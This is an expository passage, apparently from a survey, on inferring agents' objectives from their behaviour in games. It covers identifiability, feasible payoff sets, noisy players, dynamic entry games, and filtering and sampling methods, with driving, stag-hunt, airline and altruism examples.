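Different objectives can also produce the same equilibrium when no constraint limits the players, as in Li and colleagues' game of two players who jointly push a quantity towards zero. An objective is identifiable if enough data of the given kind would determine it. The objectives in this game are not identifiable, so the observer needs another kind of data or has to see the same players in a different game.

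### A car stuck behind another

The following example is invented and much simpler than real traffic. A car follows another on a road where it cannot overtake. Half of the drivers on this road prefer about 6 metres per second and half prefer about 14, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so the prior over the rear driver's preferred speed θ has two peaks:

p(θ) = ½N(6, 1) + ½N(14, 1).

The rear car travels at θ or at the front car's speed, whichever is lower. The observing agent measures the rear car's speed with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5.

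| Front car (m/s) | Rear car, measured (m/s) | Posterior for the rear driver's preferred speed | Maximum likelihood estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 13.5 | mean 13.6, standard deviation 0.45 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 4 | about 50% on each peak | any speed from 4 upwards |
| 10 | 10 | about 99.9% on the fast peak | any speed from 10 upwards |

With the front car at 17, the rear driver is free to choose a speed, so the measurement rules out the slow group and reduces the standard deviation within the fast group from 1 to 0.45.

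If the front car is travelling at 4, nearly all drivers in both groups would also travel at 4, so the observing agent learns almost nothing. Watching for longer would barely help, because even unlimited readings could only rule out preferences below 4. About 2% of the slow group have such preferences, so ruling them out would raise the probability that the driver is in the fast group from 50% to 50.6%.

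When the front car travels at 10, it also holds up the rear car, but the observation nearly settles which group the driver belongs to, because a driver from the slow group would almost never go that fast. Within the fast group, the estimate is still centred on about 14 with a standard deviation of about 1, as it was before the measurement.

Maximum likelihood gives the same poor estimate in both blocked cases, although one posterior is split between two speeds and the other is concentrated around one. Every preference at or above the front car's speed fits equally well, so a gradient search that starts at 12 stays at 12, a speed that few drivers in either group prefer. With the front car at 10, a MAP estimate does better and gives 14. With the front car at 4, the posterior is equally high at 6 and 14, so the MAP estimate is whichever of the two the search finds.

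How much a manoeuvre reveals depends on the prior as well as the situation. If the slow group preferred 2 metres per second instead of 6, the same reading of 4 behind the same slow car would give the fast group a probability of about 91%. The posterior keeps the prior's shape wherever the likelihood is flat, so if the prior is wrong about preferred speeds above 4, observations behind that slow car will never correct it.

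### All the objectives that fit

An observer without a prior they trust can look for every objective that is consistent with the behaviour. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) studies this feasible reward set, which contains all reward functions under which the observed strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The paper uses a version of the stag hunt to show how large the set can be. In this game, two hunters each choose between stag and hare, and they do best by hunting stag together.

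If the observer sees both players hunt stag, it can infer only that neither would have gained by switching to hare while the other kept hunting stag. This gives one inequality per player, and neither inequality includes the payoffs for both hunting hare. The table shows a true game and two others that fit the observation equally well, with player 1's payoff first.

| Player 1, player 2 | True game | First alternative | Second alternative |
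| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Hunting hare together is also an equilibrium in the true game, but not in the first alternative, where stag is better for each player whatever the other does. The second alternative has equilibria in which one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare, which the true game does not have.

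The error would matter as soon as the observer is one of the players and considers changing its own behaviour. If player 1 committed to hunting hare, player 2 would do the same in the true game but would keep hunting stag in the first alternative. The feasible sets of single-agent problems also contain useless members, such as a reward that is the same everywhere. But as Freihaut and Ramponi point out, all of a single agent's optimal strategies are worth the same to it, whereas different equilibria of a game can have very different values.

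Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, work out how much data it takes to learn the feasible payoff set itself for two players with n actions each, whose independent choices the observer records round by round. The estimate has error at most ε if every payoff table in the true set is within ε of one in the estimated set, and vice versa.

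If the players are at an exact equilibrium, there may be no number of observations that is always enough. For example, a commuter who takes the back road one day in a thousand must find the two roads equally good, because otherwise they would always take the better one. A commuter who never takes the back road may find it far worse. The two commuters have very different feasible sets, but there is about a 90% chance that the first won't take the back road in a hundred days of observation, and so will look the same as the second. If the first took it even more rarely, they would be harder still to tell apart.

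The problem becomes learnable if every action that a player uses has at least some minimum probability. Apart from the observations needed to see each of these actions at least once, the number required to succeed with probability 1 − δ then grows as

(n + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

It is also learnable if the players are only near an equilibrium, meaning that nobody could gain more than α by switching. The requirement is then (n + ln(1/δ)) / (ε²α) for small ε, so it still goes to infinity as α approaches zero. In both cases, Barbara and colleagues show that a simple method achieves the best possible rate. It counts how often the players take each action, then returns every payoff table for which those frequencies are an equilibrium.

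These rates describe how quickly an observer can learn the boundary of the set, but they do not make the set smaller. Even with unlimited data, the set contains the game in which every payoff is zero.

### What noisy players reveal

The set shrinks if the hunters are noisy, as in a quantal response equilibrium, because the frequencies of their choices then carry information too. Let the payoffs be A for hunting stag together, D for hunting hare together, B for hunting hare alone and C for hunting stag alone. Freihaut and Ramponi take an example in which player 1 hunts stag 78% of the time and player 2 hunts stag 89% of the time, with known rationality parameters of 0.5 and 1. Dividing each player's log-odds by the rationality parameter gives

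0.89(A − B) − 0.11(D − C) = 2.53 and 0.78(A − B) − 0.22(D − C) = 2.09.

The solution is A − B ≈ 3 and D − C ≈ 1, which matches the true game and rules out both alternatives. The four payoffs remain unknown because only the differences affect behaviour.

The inference depends heavily on the assumption that both players have the same payoffs, because without it each player would contribute one equation with two unknowns. Even with that assumption, the two equations would have been identical if the hunters had been equally noisy and had hunted stag equally often.

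Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on noise to leave the game with a single equilibrium. This works in this example, but not at every noise level. If both rationality parameters were 5, the game would have another equilibrium in which each player hunts stag less than 1% of the time. Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove uniqueness under a condition on the players' costs that holds in zero-sum games, among others, but not in this game. They also note that different costs can lead to the same equilibrium, so the players' objectives can remain ambiguous even when the equilibrium is unique.

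A player's choices reveal only its average payoff from each action, weighted by how often the other player takes each of their own actions. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the ambiguity about the reward largely disappears in a zero-sum game if the reward is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own action and one that depends on the other's. In a one-shot game, however, this assumption also removes the strategic problem, because a player's best action no longer depends on what the other player does.

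Another way to get beyond the average is to see the player respond to several different strategies. Wu and colleagues analyse this for a leader with m actions and a noisy follower with n. If the leader plays action i with probability xᵢ, the earlier formula for noisy choices becomes, for the follower's actions j and k,

ln[P(j)/P(k)] = λ Σᵢ xᵢ(vᵢⱼ − vᵢₖ),

where vᵢⱼ is the follower's payoff. One leader strategy therefore gives n − 1 independent equations, and m linearly independent strategies give m(n − 1). This is exactly the number of payoff differences that influence the follower. So m strategies are enough however many actions the follower has, provided the leader sees the follower's probabilities. If the leader sees only individual actions, the number of rounds typically grows a little faster than mn. For perfectly rational followers, by contrast, the methods that Wu and colleagues cite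 can need exponentially many.

Wu and colleagues give an example of what a leader cannot learn from a perfectly rational follower. Whatever the leader does, the follower gets 0.9 from one action and 1 from another. A perfectly rational follower never takes the worse action, so the leader never learns how much worse it is. A less rational follower with λ = 7.6, a value they take from experiments with people, takes the worse action about 32% of the time, and this frequency corresponds to a payoff difference of 0.1.

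That information matters a lot to the leader, who gets either 100 or −99 when the follower takes the worse action, depending on the leader's own choice. The leader's best action against a rational follower gains 1.1 per round. Against this noisy follower, the same action loses about 31 per round on average, while the leader's other action gains about 32.

These results assume that the observer knows λ. Doubling all the follower's payoffs and halving λ would leave behaviour unchanged, so an observer who does not know λ can learn only the relative sizes of the payoff differences.

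### How many situations an observer needs

Objectives are harder to infer in games that unfold over time, because each choice depends on expected future gains as well as immediate ones. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) work out how much variation the data must contain to identify payoffs in these games. Their standard example is a firm that decides in each period whether to serve a market. Its profit depends on the state of the market (such as demand), its own action and whether a rival is present. Random shocks make the firm's choices noisy, and the observer knows how the firm discounts the future.

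Some changes to the firm's payoffs cannot affect its choices, because the firm gets back later what it loses now. Suppose the firm received a bonus h(x) whenever the market was in state x, but also had to pay the discounted value of the bonus it could expect in the next period. Its payoff would change by

h(x) − β Σ P(x′ | x, a, b) h(x′),

where β is the discount factor and P is the transition law, which gives the probability of each next state x′ given the current state, the firm's action a and the rival's action b. Added up over time, the payments cancel and leave only the initial h(x), whatever the firm does. No observation under this transition law can reveal the change. Under a different law, for example after a reform that makes it slower to leave a market, the payments would no longer cancel.

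Other changes in the firm's payoff do not affect its behaviour because it must choose before it knows the rival's action, so it responds to an average over the rival's possible actions. For example, a change may not depend on the firm's own action and may have the same average over the rival's actions in every state. The firm then expects the same extra amount whatever it does now and wherever the market goes next, so it has no reason to act differently. Changing the rival's policy, the rule that gives its probability of each action in each state, can reveal such a change, but changing the transition law cannot.

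Counting these invisible changes shows how many rival policies the observer needs. Let M be the number of states and K the number of independent ways in which the rival's action can enter the payoff. With one rival that is either present or absent and no further restrictions, K is 2. An invisible change consists of MK numbers, plus one constant average for each of the E observed policies. Each policy imposes M equations, one per state, which leaves at least

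MK + E − ME = MK − (M − 1)E

invisible directions. One is harmless, since adding the same constant to every payoff never affects behaviour. To remove the others, the observer needs at least

E = ⌈(MK − 1)/(M − 1)⌉

distinct rival policies, where the brackets mean rounding up.

In the smallest case, with two states, two actions for the firm and two for the rival, the formula gives three rival policies. Under one transition law, these supply six independent equations for the eight unknown payoffs. A second law adds a seventh equation, which determines the payoffs up to the constant. With only two rival policies, a further direction in the payoffs would remain undetermined under any number of transition laws.

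The number of policies the observer needs grows quickly with the number of rivals. If each of five rivals can be present or absent and every combination may have its own effect on profit, K is 32 and the observer needs 33 policies, assuming there are at least 32 states. If the rivals' effects add up, K is 6 and seven policies are enough. In this additive case, a single transition law can also be enough, though it may require more policies.

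### Identified but barely measured

Meeting the count makes it possible in principle to solve for the payoffs, but the answer may still be useless in practice. Liu and Lin write, "Identified is not the same as measured." For example, three rival policies that enter a market with probabilities 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 are distinct and may satisfy the formula, but they differ very little.

Ignoring future payoffs, let Δ₁ be the firm's advantage from entering when the rival is present and Δ₀ its advantage when the rival is absent. If the rival enters with probability q, the firm's choices reveal only the average (1 − q)Δ₀ + qΔ₁. When q changes from 0.500 to 0.502, this average changes by only 0.002 × (Δ₁ − Δ₀). An error of 0.01 in measuring each average therefore leads to an error of about 7 in the estimated effect of the rival, Δ₁ − Δ₀.

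Liu and Lin's attenuation bound makes this general. Let η be the largest distance of any observed rival's policy from a common baseline, and let d be the largest number of rivals whose actions affect the payoff jointly. The strength of the weakest signal about the payoffs, measured by the smallest relevant singular value of the system of equations, is then at most

κη^d,

where κ is a constant that does not depend on how many transition laws or policies the observer has seen. The exponent comes from the assumption that rivals randomise independently given the state. If an effect occurs only when two particular rivals are both present, the data separate it from their individual effects only to the extent that both policies vary. When each varies by 0.1, the usable variation is about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

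The weakest signal becomes precise only if nη^(2d) grows without limit, where n is the number of independent markets. If rivals' policies vary a tenth as much, an observer therefore needs about 100 times as many markets to measure the effect of a single rival equally well, and about 10,000 times as many to measure a joint effect of two.

Simulations with one rival and 2,000 markets show the same pattern. Liu and Lin changed only how much the rival's policies differed, raising η from 0.02 to 0.40. The confidence interval for the rival's effect narrowed from a width of about 8.8 to 0.3, while the interval for payoffs that did not depend on the rival stayed at around 0.11.

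Liu and Lin then studied a real case, American Airlines' decisions to serve routes on which Southwest was a potential rival. The data cover 241 US routes from 2016 to 2019, with 2,204 combinations of route and quarter. Southwest was active in 95.4% of these, which leaves little variation to learn from. They used 12 market states and split the data by period and route length into six groups to obtain different rival policies. The formula requires only three policies here, but the data still left six of the 48 payoff directions undetermined. One of the six is the constant, which no data can determine. The market states record what the airlines did in the previous quarter, and Liu and Lin prove that states of this kind can hide some directions however many policies there are. This may partly explain the other undetermined directions.

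The directions that the data did determine were estimated too imprecisely to be much more useful. For the best-measured effect involving Southwest, the 95% confidence interval was 52.7 units of log-odds wide. American's observed choices span only 8.9 units, roughly the distance between a 1% and a 99% chance of serving a route. By a rough calculation, narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information. The data also did not reject a model in which American ignores Southwest.

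The variation in Southwest's behaviour may be even less useful than it looks. A typical estimate of its policy in a given state and group was based on eight observations. Liu and Lin repeated the analysis with the data divided in other ways, and in three of the five versions the differences between groups were no larger than sampling noise would produce. The exercise covered only one pair of airlines, and it checked the data without trying to estimate Southwest's effect. But an observer could run the same check on other data before estimating anything, because η depends only on how the rivals behaved.

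### What adds information

Watching an agent interact with different partners helps reveal its objective if those partners behave differently. An observer who wants to know how much a driver values keeping a safe distance will learn more from seeing that driver meet one timid and one pushy driver than from seeing ten meetings with similar drivers. An observer can likewise learn about a person's aims by watching them in several groups.

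However, the objective has to stay the same throughout. Liu and Lin warn that when an observer pools markets of different types, the rival's policy may seem to vary between groups only because the mix of markets differs, and this variation does not help identify the objective. A traffic dataset that pools many drivers carries the same risk.

Varying the environment helps in a different way, by changing what the agent can do or what its actions lead to. Adding an overtaking lane would immediately reveal much about the driver stuck behind the slow car, but it would not reveal payoffs that only a change in the other players' behaviour would expose.

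An observer who is also a player can create the variation by changing its own actions. In the two-car example, suppose the observing agent drives the front car at 4 metres per second, then speeds up to 10. A driver from the fast group will follow at 10, while one from the slow group will level off at around 6. Either response makes the observer nearly certain which group the driver is in, which it could not learn however long it continued at 4. An agent can plan its actions partly to learn, though tests like this may take extra time or reduce safety.

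Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, analyse deliberate tests in repeated games between a leader and a noisy follower. They measure success by the leader's shortfall, which is how much less it earns by planning with the estimated rewards than with the true ones. This measure ignores errors that don't affect the leader's decision, but passive observation can fail even by this more lenient standard. They construct a game in which, if the leader always keeps to the same strategy, no method can guarantee a shortfall below a certain positive amount with probability above one half. This holds whichever strategy the leader keeps to and however many observations are made.

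Their alternative begins with a warm-up phase, in which the leader tries a range of strategies computed in advance. In every later round, the leader makes a maximum likelihood estimate of the follower's reward weights from all the responses so far, then plays the strategy that would be most informative about the combinations of weights that are still most uncertain. After K such rounds, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this dependence on K in the worst case.

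The guarantee requires a long warm-up if the follower is nearly rational. The number of warm-up rounds contains the factor exp(2ηS), where η is now the follower's rationality parameter and S is a limit on the size of the reward weights. If ηS is 5, this factor alone is about 22,000. The method can run with a shorter warm-up or none, but without the same guarantee.

Bergerault and colleagues tested the method in a simulated wildlife reserve, where rangers choose patrols and a poacher responds. It performed about as well as or better than every alternative, including random patrols and methods that learned from equilibrium play by an expert. The simulated poacher responded to each patrol in isolation, as the method assumes. But a real poacher who noticed that the rangers were experimenting could avoid the most valuable areas until they had finished.

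## Computing a posterior by filtering and sampling

An observing agent that cannot run tests can still track its uncertainty, but it needs the posterior or a good approximation to do so. Filters update the posterior whenever a new observation arrives, which suits a robot in traffic. Samplers process a complete recording and may take minutes or hours. Solving games usually takes most of the computing time, so running time depends heavily on how many candidate objectives a method has to try.

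### Trying many objectives at once

A particle filter represents the posterior by a set of candidate values of θ, called particles, each with a weight. It draws the particles from the prior and starts them with equal weights. For each new observation, it then takes these steps:

1. It solves the game once for every particle.
2. It multiplies each particle's weight by the likelihood of the observation at that particle's equilibrium.
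3. It rescales the weights so that they add up to one.
4. If a few particles now hold nearly all the weight, it draws a new set from the old one, copying heavy particles and dropping light ones. It changes the copies slightly so that they are not identical.

In the earlier game on a line, player 2 settles at 2θ/3 when nothing limits its position. Three particles with θ at 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 predict positions of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. If the observer measures 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the weights become 3.5%, 70.5% and 26%. A second measurement of 0.7 raises the weight on θ = 1.2 to about 96%.

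A particle filter can represent a posterior of any shape, including one with several peaks, and the game solver need not be differentiable. However, the number of particles needed grows quickly with the number of unknown parameters, and the filter has to solve a game for every particle at every step. Suppose the data would confine each parameter to a tenth of its original range. About one random particle in 100 would fall in the right region with two parameters, and about one in a million with six.

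A subtler problem is that redrawing particles after uninformative observations can shift the estimated posterior by chance. When every particle predicts the same behaviour, the weights correctly stay the same, but each redraw randomly changes how many particles are at each peak. With 100 particles split equally between two peaks, 100 redraws (ten seconds at ten updates a second) typically change each peak's share by about 40 percentage points. Redrawing only when the weights have become very uneven largely prevents this.

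If only a few objectives are plausible, the filter can keep one weight for each. *Intention Communication and Hypothesis Likelihood in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (2022) describes such a filter, which compares open-loop Nash solutions with the paths the agents took over the last few steps and gives more weight to hypotheses whose solutions come closer. Before each comparison, the filter allows for a change of intention. If drivers have a 5% chance of switching between two intentions at each step, a hypothesis whose weight has fallen to 1% rises to about 6%. The filter can therefore recover from an early mistake, but it cannot infer an objective that is not on its list.

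Particles can also represent equilibria. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) assume that the robot knows everyone's objectives but not which equilibrium they will play, for example on which side two people will pass each other. Their solver always reaches the same equilibrium from the same starting strategies, so each particle is a set of starting strategies. The robot solves the game from each one, compares the predictions with what happens, and follows its own strategy in the most probable equilibrium. In simulations, this improved the robot's predictions and lowered the cost for all players.

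Peters and colleagues suggest that the framework could also cover unknown objectives. Each particle would need both a θ and a starting strategy. This would help with the driver who passes a parked van on the unexpected side, but would multiply the number of games.

### A Gaussian passed through the solver

An unscented Kalman filter needs far fewer candidates because it assumes that the posterior is a single Gaussian. Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2020), in *LUCIDGames*, use one to estimate other drivers' objectives during an encounter. The filter stores a mean μ and a covariance V for the q unknown numbers in θ. It first adds a small amount to V, since objectives may drift, and then picks 2q + 1 candidates known as sigma points:

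θ₀ = μ, and θᵢ = μ ± (√(cV))ᵢ for i from 1 to q.

The subscript selects a column of the matrix square root, and c sets the spacing of the points. With one unknown number and c = 3, the points are the mean and the values 1.7 standard deviations above and below it.

For each point, the filter solves the game that the drivers faced one time step ago and moves everyone forward by one step. This gives a predicted current state xᵢ. With weights mᵢ that add up to one, the filter then computes

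- x̄ = Σ mᵢxᵢ, the average prediction
- P = Σ mᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ + R, the spread of the predictions plus the measurement noise R
- S = Σ mᵢ(θᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ, which measures how the predictions vary with the objective
- K = SP⁻¹, the gain, which converts an error in the prediction into a correction to θ.

(In practice the central point often gets a different weight in the second and third sums.) When the observing agent measures the actual state x, the new mean and covariance are

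μ + K(x − x̄) and V − KPKᵀ.

The mean moves in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and the covariance shrinks by an amount that depends on how much the objective affected the prediction. The filter estimates that effect from the differences between the sigma points' predictions, so it doesn't need the solver's derivatives.

This works well when the belief is single-peaked and the observation is uninformative. Suppose the observer believes that a driver prefers about 14 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 1, and the driver is stuck behind a car travelling at 4. All three sigma points predict a speed of 4, so S and K are zero and the belief does not change, apart from the small allowance for drift. The observer can tell from the covariance, which has not shrunk, that the measurement was uninformative, but could not tell this from a point estimate.

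Le Cleac'h and colleagues give each simulated driver three unknown numbers: a preferred speed, a preferred lane and a weight on keeping away from other cars, which they treat as a measure of aggressiveness. With three cars, one of them the robot, θ has six numbers and the filter uses 13 sigma points, solving the games in parallel on a 16-core processor. In 50 runs of a ramp merge, the planner and filter together averaged 132 updates per second with two cars, 38 with three and 11 with four. The often quoted rate of 40 Hz comes from the three-car figure. With three cars, the mean update time was 26 milliseconds and the standard deviation was 38, so some updates must have taken much longer than average.

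They tested the estimates in overtaking, merging and avoiding an obstacle, again with 50 runs. Within 12 seconds, the error in preferred speed had fallen by a factor of 100 and the error in preferred lane by a factor of 20, while the error in aggressiveness had only halved. The weight on keeping away from other cars has no effect until the cars are close together, so most of the driving provided no information about it.

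Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because a driver's aggressiveness becomes visible as soon as it affects anyone's path. The argument is good when the goal is to predict the next second or so, but weaker when a car must choose a gap before it gets close to the other driver.

The three-second predictions were off by about 4 metres at first, but after roughly one second of observation they were nearly as good as those of a planner that knew the true objectives. On an open road, assuming that every car would continue in a straight line at constant speed did almost as well. The filter's advantage was much larger in the merge, and when the cars had to avoid an obstacle, its error was around half that of the straight-line prediction. The simulated drivers had noisy estimates of one another's objectives, which makes the test somewhat harder than one in which they know those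 objectives exactly, but they still computed Nash equilibria with costs of the assumed form.

The planner also makes some use of the remaining uncertainty. It fits ellipses around the trajectories it has already computed for the sigma points, for example to cover 95% of the distribution. It then solves the game for the mean objective, with the added constraint that the robot must stay outside the ellipses. In one simulation, the robot and a human-driven car both had to get around an obstacle. At first the ellipses covered both the possibility that the other car would cut in and that it would yield, so the robot slowed down. As the robot observed the other car, the ellipses shrank and the robot sped up again. Without the ellipses, it didn't slow down.

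### Left or straight

The single Gaussian works poorly when the driver may be doing one of two quite different things. Suppose the driver is equally likely to be heading for a point 20 metres straight ahead or one 20 metres to the left, give or take a metre. The Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is centred 10 metres ahead and 10 metres to the left, probably on the pavement. Its standard deviation along the line between the two destinations is about 14 metres, and its density is about 1.6 times higher at the centre than at either destination.

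The sigma points are no better. With c = 3, three of the five lie within 2 metres of the centre, and the other two lie 10 metres beyond the driver's two possible destinations. The filter would therefore solve five games without trying either destination. An ellipse around the resulting trajectories would probably cover both routes and the space between them, so the robot might wait for a car that would never cross its path.

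The updates can also be wrong. For the earlier prior with peaks at 6 and 14 metres per second, the matching Gaussian has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4.1. Suppose the observer sees a driver held up at 10. The driver almost certainly belongs to the fast group, but the filter, with c = 3, moves its mean only to 11.4, with a standard deviation of 2.7. It gives a 30% probability to preferences below 10, when the correct figure is under 0.1%.

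Le Cleac'h and colleagues note that their approach could use a mixture of several Gaussians instead. Using two would double the number of games to solve, which is computationally feasible for two or three cars. But someone has to choose the number of Gaussians and their starting points, which is easy when the possible objectives are the exits of a junction and harder when they are less familiar.

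### When the observer already knows the strategies

In a game with a limited number of states and actions, an observer who watches for long enough can estimate the players' whole strategies, that is, how often each player takes each action in each state. Lin and colleagues assume this has happened. Their likelihood is one if the observed strategies form an equilibrium under the rewards r, and zero if they do not. The posterior is therefore the Gaussian prior with all the inconsistent rewards cut away. To find its peak, the MAP estimate, they minimise

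(r − μ)ᵀV⁻¹(r − μ),

where μ and V are now the prior's mean and covariance, subject to linear inequalities which ensure that neither player could do better with another action. This is a quadratic programme, a standard type of problem with fast solvers, and it requires no equilibrium solving at all.

Lin and colleagues applied the method to a simplified football game on a grid of 4 by 5 squares, where two players can move, stand still or shoot. The observer had to infer how likely each player was to score from each square. They tried three prior means. The vague one only rewarded having the ball, the middling one placed the goals roughly, and the good one placed them exactly. They combined each mean with two covariances. One treated all rewards as independent, and the other linked them so that the chance of scoring depended only on where the shooter stood and all other actions in the same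 state had equal rewards.

The errors in the table are root-mean-square errors in the estimated chances of scoring. The wins are the share of decided games won by a player using the learned rewards against an opponent who knew the true ones. These games were played after a change in how often players lost the ball in a tackle.

| Prior mean | Error, independent | Wins, independent | Error, linked | Wins, linked |
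| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague | 0.454 | 0% | 0.067 | 49.6% |
| Middling | 0.217 | 37.6% | 0.039 | 49.7% |
| Good | 0.206 | 37.6% | 0.026 | 49.2% |

A prior with a vague mean and correlated rewards did much better than one with a good mean and independent rewards. Each observed choice restricts only a few rewards, and the others stay close to their prior values unless the prior correlates them, in which case what the observer learns in one state carries over to many more. The correlations in this experiment were correct, though, and incorrect ones would have spread errors in the same way.

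The player who won 0% did worse than random play, which won 22.8%. The vague prior rewards possession, so this player had probably learned to value keeping the ball more than scoring.

The observer could not infer some rewards accurately because the players' behaviour revealed little about them. When tackles rarely succeed, a player can usually dribble all the way to the goal. If each tackle has a 20% chance of winning the ball, a player reaches the goal at least 41% of the time, and so never shoots from squares where the chance of scoring is 10% or 30%. The observer therefore cannot tell the 10% squares from the 30% squares, and its estimates for them became less accurate as tackles became less effective. In Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, a single-agent method with a similar prior did much worse,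 and its estimated rewards tended to be far from the true ones.

The zero-sum assumption is important because it gives each game a single value, and Lin and colleagues also assume a unique equilibrium. Other games may have several equilibria, and the probability of the observed behaviour then depends on how the players choose between them. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) keeps the Bayesian method for three special cases. In the first, the players cooperate to maximise their total reward. In the second, the equilibrium gives both players their best possible outcome. In the third, neither player is hurt if the other deviates from the equilibrium.

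When players choose the Nash or correlated equilibrium with the highest total value, Lin and colleagues know of no linear test that identifies it, so they use a linear programme that returns one set of rewards and no posterior. In two small grid games where players had to reach home, the programme recovered the rewards exactly under the Nash assumption, while a single-agent method had errors of 0.27 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the observer had to know both the players' complete strategies and which kind of equilibrium they were using.

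### Self-interest and concern for others

A player's behaviour may also reflect how much it cares about the other players. Someone who blocks a colleague's way may want to stand there or may want the colleague to fail. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate the two by writing the total reward of player i in a group of n as

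uᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + [wᵢ/(n − 1)] Σ rₖ(s, aₖ),

where s is the state and the sum runs over the other players. The intrinsic reward rᵢ is what the player wants for itself, and wᵢ is its altruism level. At wᵢ = 0 the player is selfish, at 1 it values the others' average welfare as much as its own, and at −1 it is equally keen to harm them. If everyone is at −1, the game is zero-sum. The model assumes that players know one another's intrinsic rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone.

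If the players are in a quantal response equilibrium, watching one group is not enough to determine their intrinsic rewards, even if the observer knows their strategies and every wᵢ. One reason is that a player's choices don't change if it receives a bonus now and repays it later, as with Liu and Lin's firm. Watching the same player in a second group can expose such a change in rewards, because different partners lead to different future states.

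Let φ and φ′ be hidden changes of this kind in the two groups, with one number for each state. They can remain hidden only if they imply the same change in the player's reward for every action a:

(I − γTₐ)φ = (I − γT′ₐ)φ′.

Here I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. Tₐ contains the probabilities of each next state when the player takes action a and its partners behave as they did in the first group, and T′ₐ contains the corresponding probabilities for the second group. With |S| states, φ and φ′ together contain 2|S| unknowns. The equations still hold if the same constant is added to all of them. The rank condition requires the equations for all the actions, stacked together, to have rank 2|S| − 1, which means that no other change to the unknowns preserves the equations. If the partners behaved identically in both groups, any φ equal to φ′ would satisfy the equations, and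 the second group would add no information.

For a selfish player, this condition determines the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. If the player cares about the others, the others' rewards could still hide some changes in the player's own, so every player has to meet the condition in two groups. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that the observer can then determine all the altruism levels exactly and all the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. An observer who overestimated one player's altruism could compensate by making the others' intrinsic rewards smaller, but the smaller rewards would then fail to explain those players' own behaviour.

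In the best case, it is enough to have three groups drawn from one more person than the game has places for. For a two-player game, that means three people playing in their three possible pairs. Assuming that intrinsic rewards depend only on a player's own action helps a lot, because it rules out the joint effects that forced Liu and Lin's observer to see many different rival policies. The proof also assumes that the exact strategies are known. With limited data, even checking the rank condition is difficult, so Villin and Dimitrakakis estimate a posterior instead.

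### Two ways to sample

Both of their samplers use Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with deliberate noise. If ψ contains all the unknown rewards and altruism levels, each step is

ψ ← ψ + (ε/2) ∇ ln p(ψ | data) + noise,

where ε is the step size and the noise has variance ε. Without the noise, the search would climb to a MAP estimate. With noise of the right size and small steps, it wanders, and spends time in each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. After a warm-up period, the values it visits serve as samples from the posterior.

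The direct sampler computes a quantal response equilibrium for the current ψ and uses the probability of the observed actions at that equilibrium as the likelihood. It must solve a game for each group at every step, and it depends on the solver finding the right equilibrium. The quantal response equilibrium is not always unique for given rewards, as the stag hunt with nearly rational players showed, although Villin and Dimitrakakis describe it as unique.

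The other sampler first infers the strategies. Using only a prior and the observed actions, it draws plausible strategies π for each group, without solving any games. In a second stage, it draws rewards and judges them by how well they explain those strategies:

p(u | π) ∝ p(u) exp(−bΔ).

The gap Δ measures how far the strategies are from equilibrium under the rewards u, and b sets how strongly the sampler penalises that distance. Villin and Dimitrakakis try two gaps. One is the most that any player could gain by deviating, which requires computing best responses. The other compares each player's strategy with a noisy response to the others' strategies, which requires only the values of the available actions. Neither requires solving for a full equilibrium. Multiple equilibria are also less of a problem, because every equilibrium has a gap of zero.

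The method tolerates deviations from a noisy best response but still treats that response as the standard, so a player with a consistent bias would distort the inferred rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore overstate slightly when they present it as making no assumption about rationality, though they acknowledge that it is unclear whether their gaps capture human irrationality. The posterior is also approximate because they treat a normalising factor as the same for all plausible strategies, although the factor typically varied by up to 20% in their checks.

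### Random games and a shared kitchen

In their main test, Villin and Dimitrakakis generated random three-player games with 512 states and drew altruism levels between −5 and 5. They observed 200 runs of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among the four groups of three that can be formed from four agents. They included MAMQL in the comparison, an existing method based on learning the values of actions. They adapted it to the same reward model but not to several groups. In the table, random guessing would give an error of 1.

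| Method | Groups | Error in altruism | Time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategies first, noisy-response gap | 4 | 0.024 | 384 |
| Strategies first, noisy-response gap | 1 | 0.352 | 296 |
| Strategies first, best-response gap | 4 | 0.392 | 684 |
| Direct sampler | 4 | 0.040 | 6,200 |
| Direct sampler | 1 | 0.059 | 900 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.855 | 312 |

Inferring strategies first was the most accurate approach and about 16 times faster than the direct sampler. The direct sampler is slow because it solves games repeatedly, which amortised inference avoids by doing most of the computation in advance. Surprisingly, the direct sampler did nearly as well with one group as with four. The prior may have supplied the missing information, since the theorem concerns what can be learned from behaviour alone. In four-player games, however, inference from a single group was extremely difficult. Having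 at least five groups helped considerably, although dividing a fixed amount of data among more groups left less for each.

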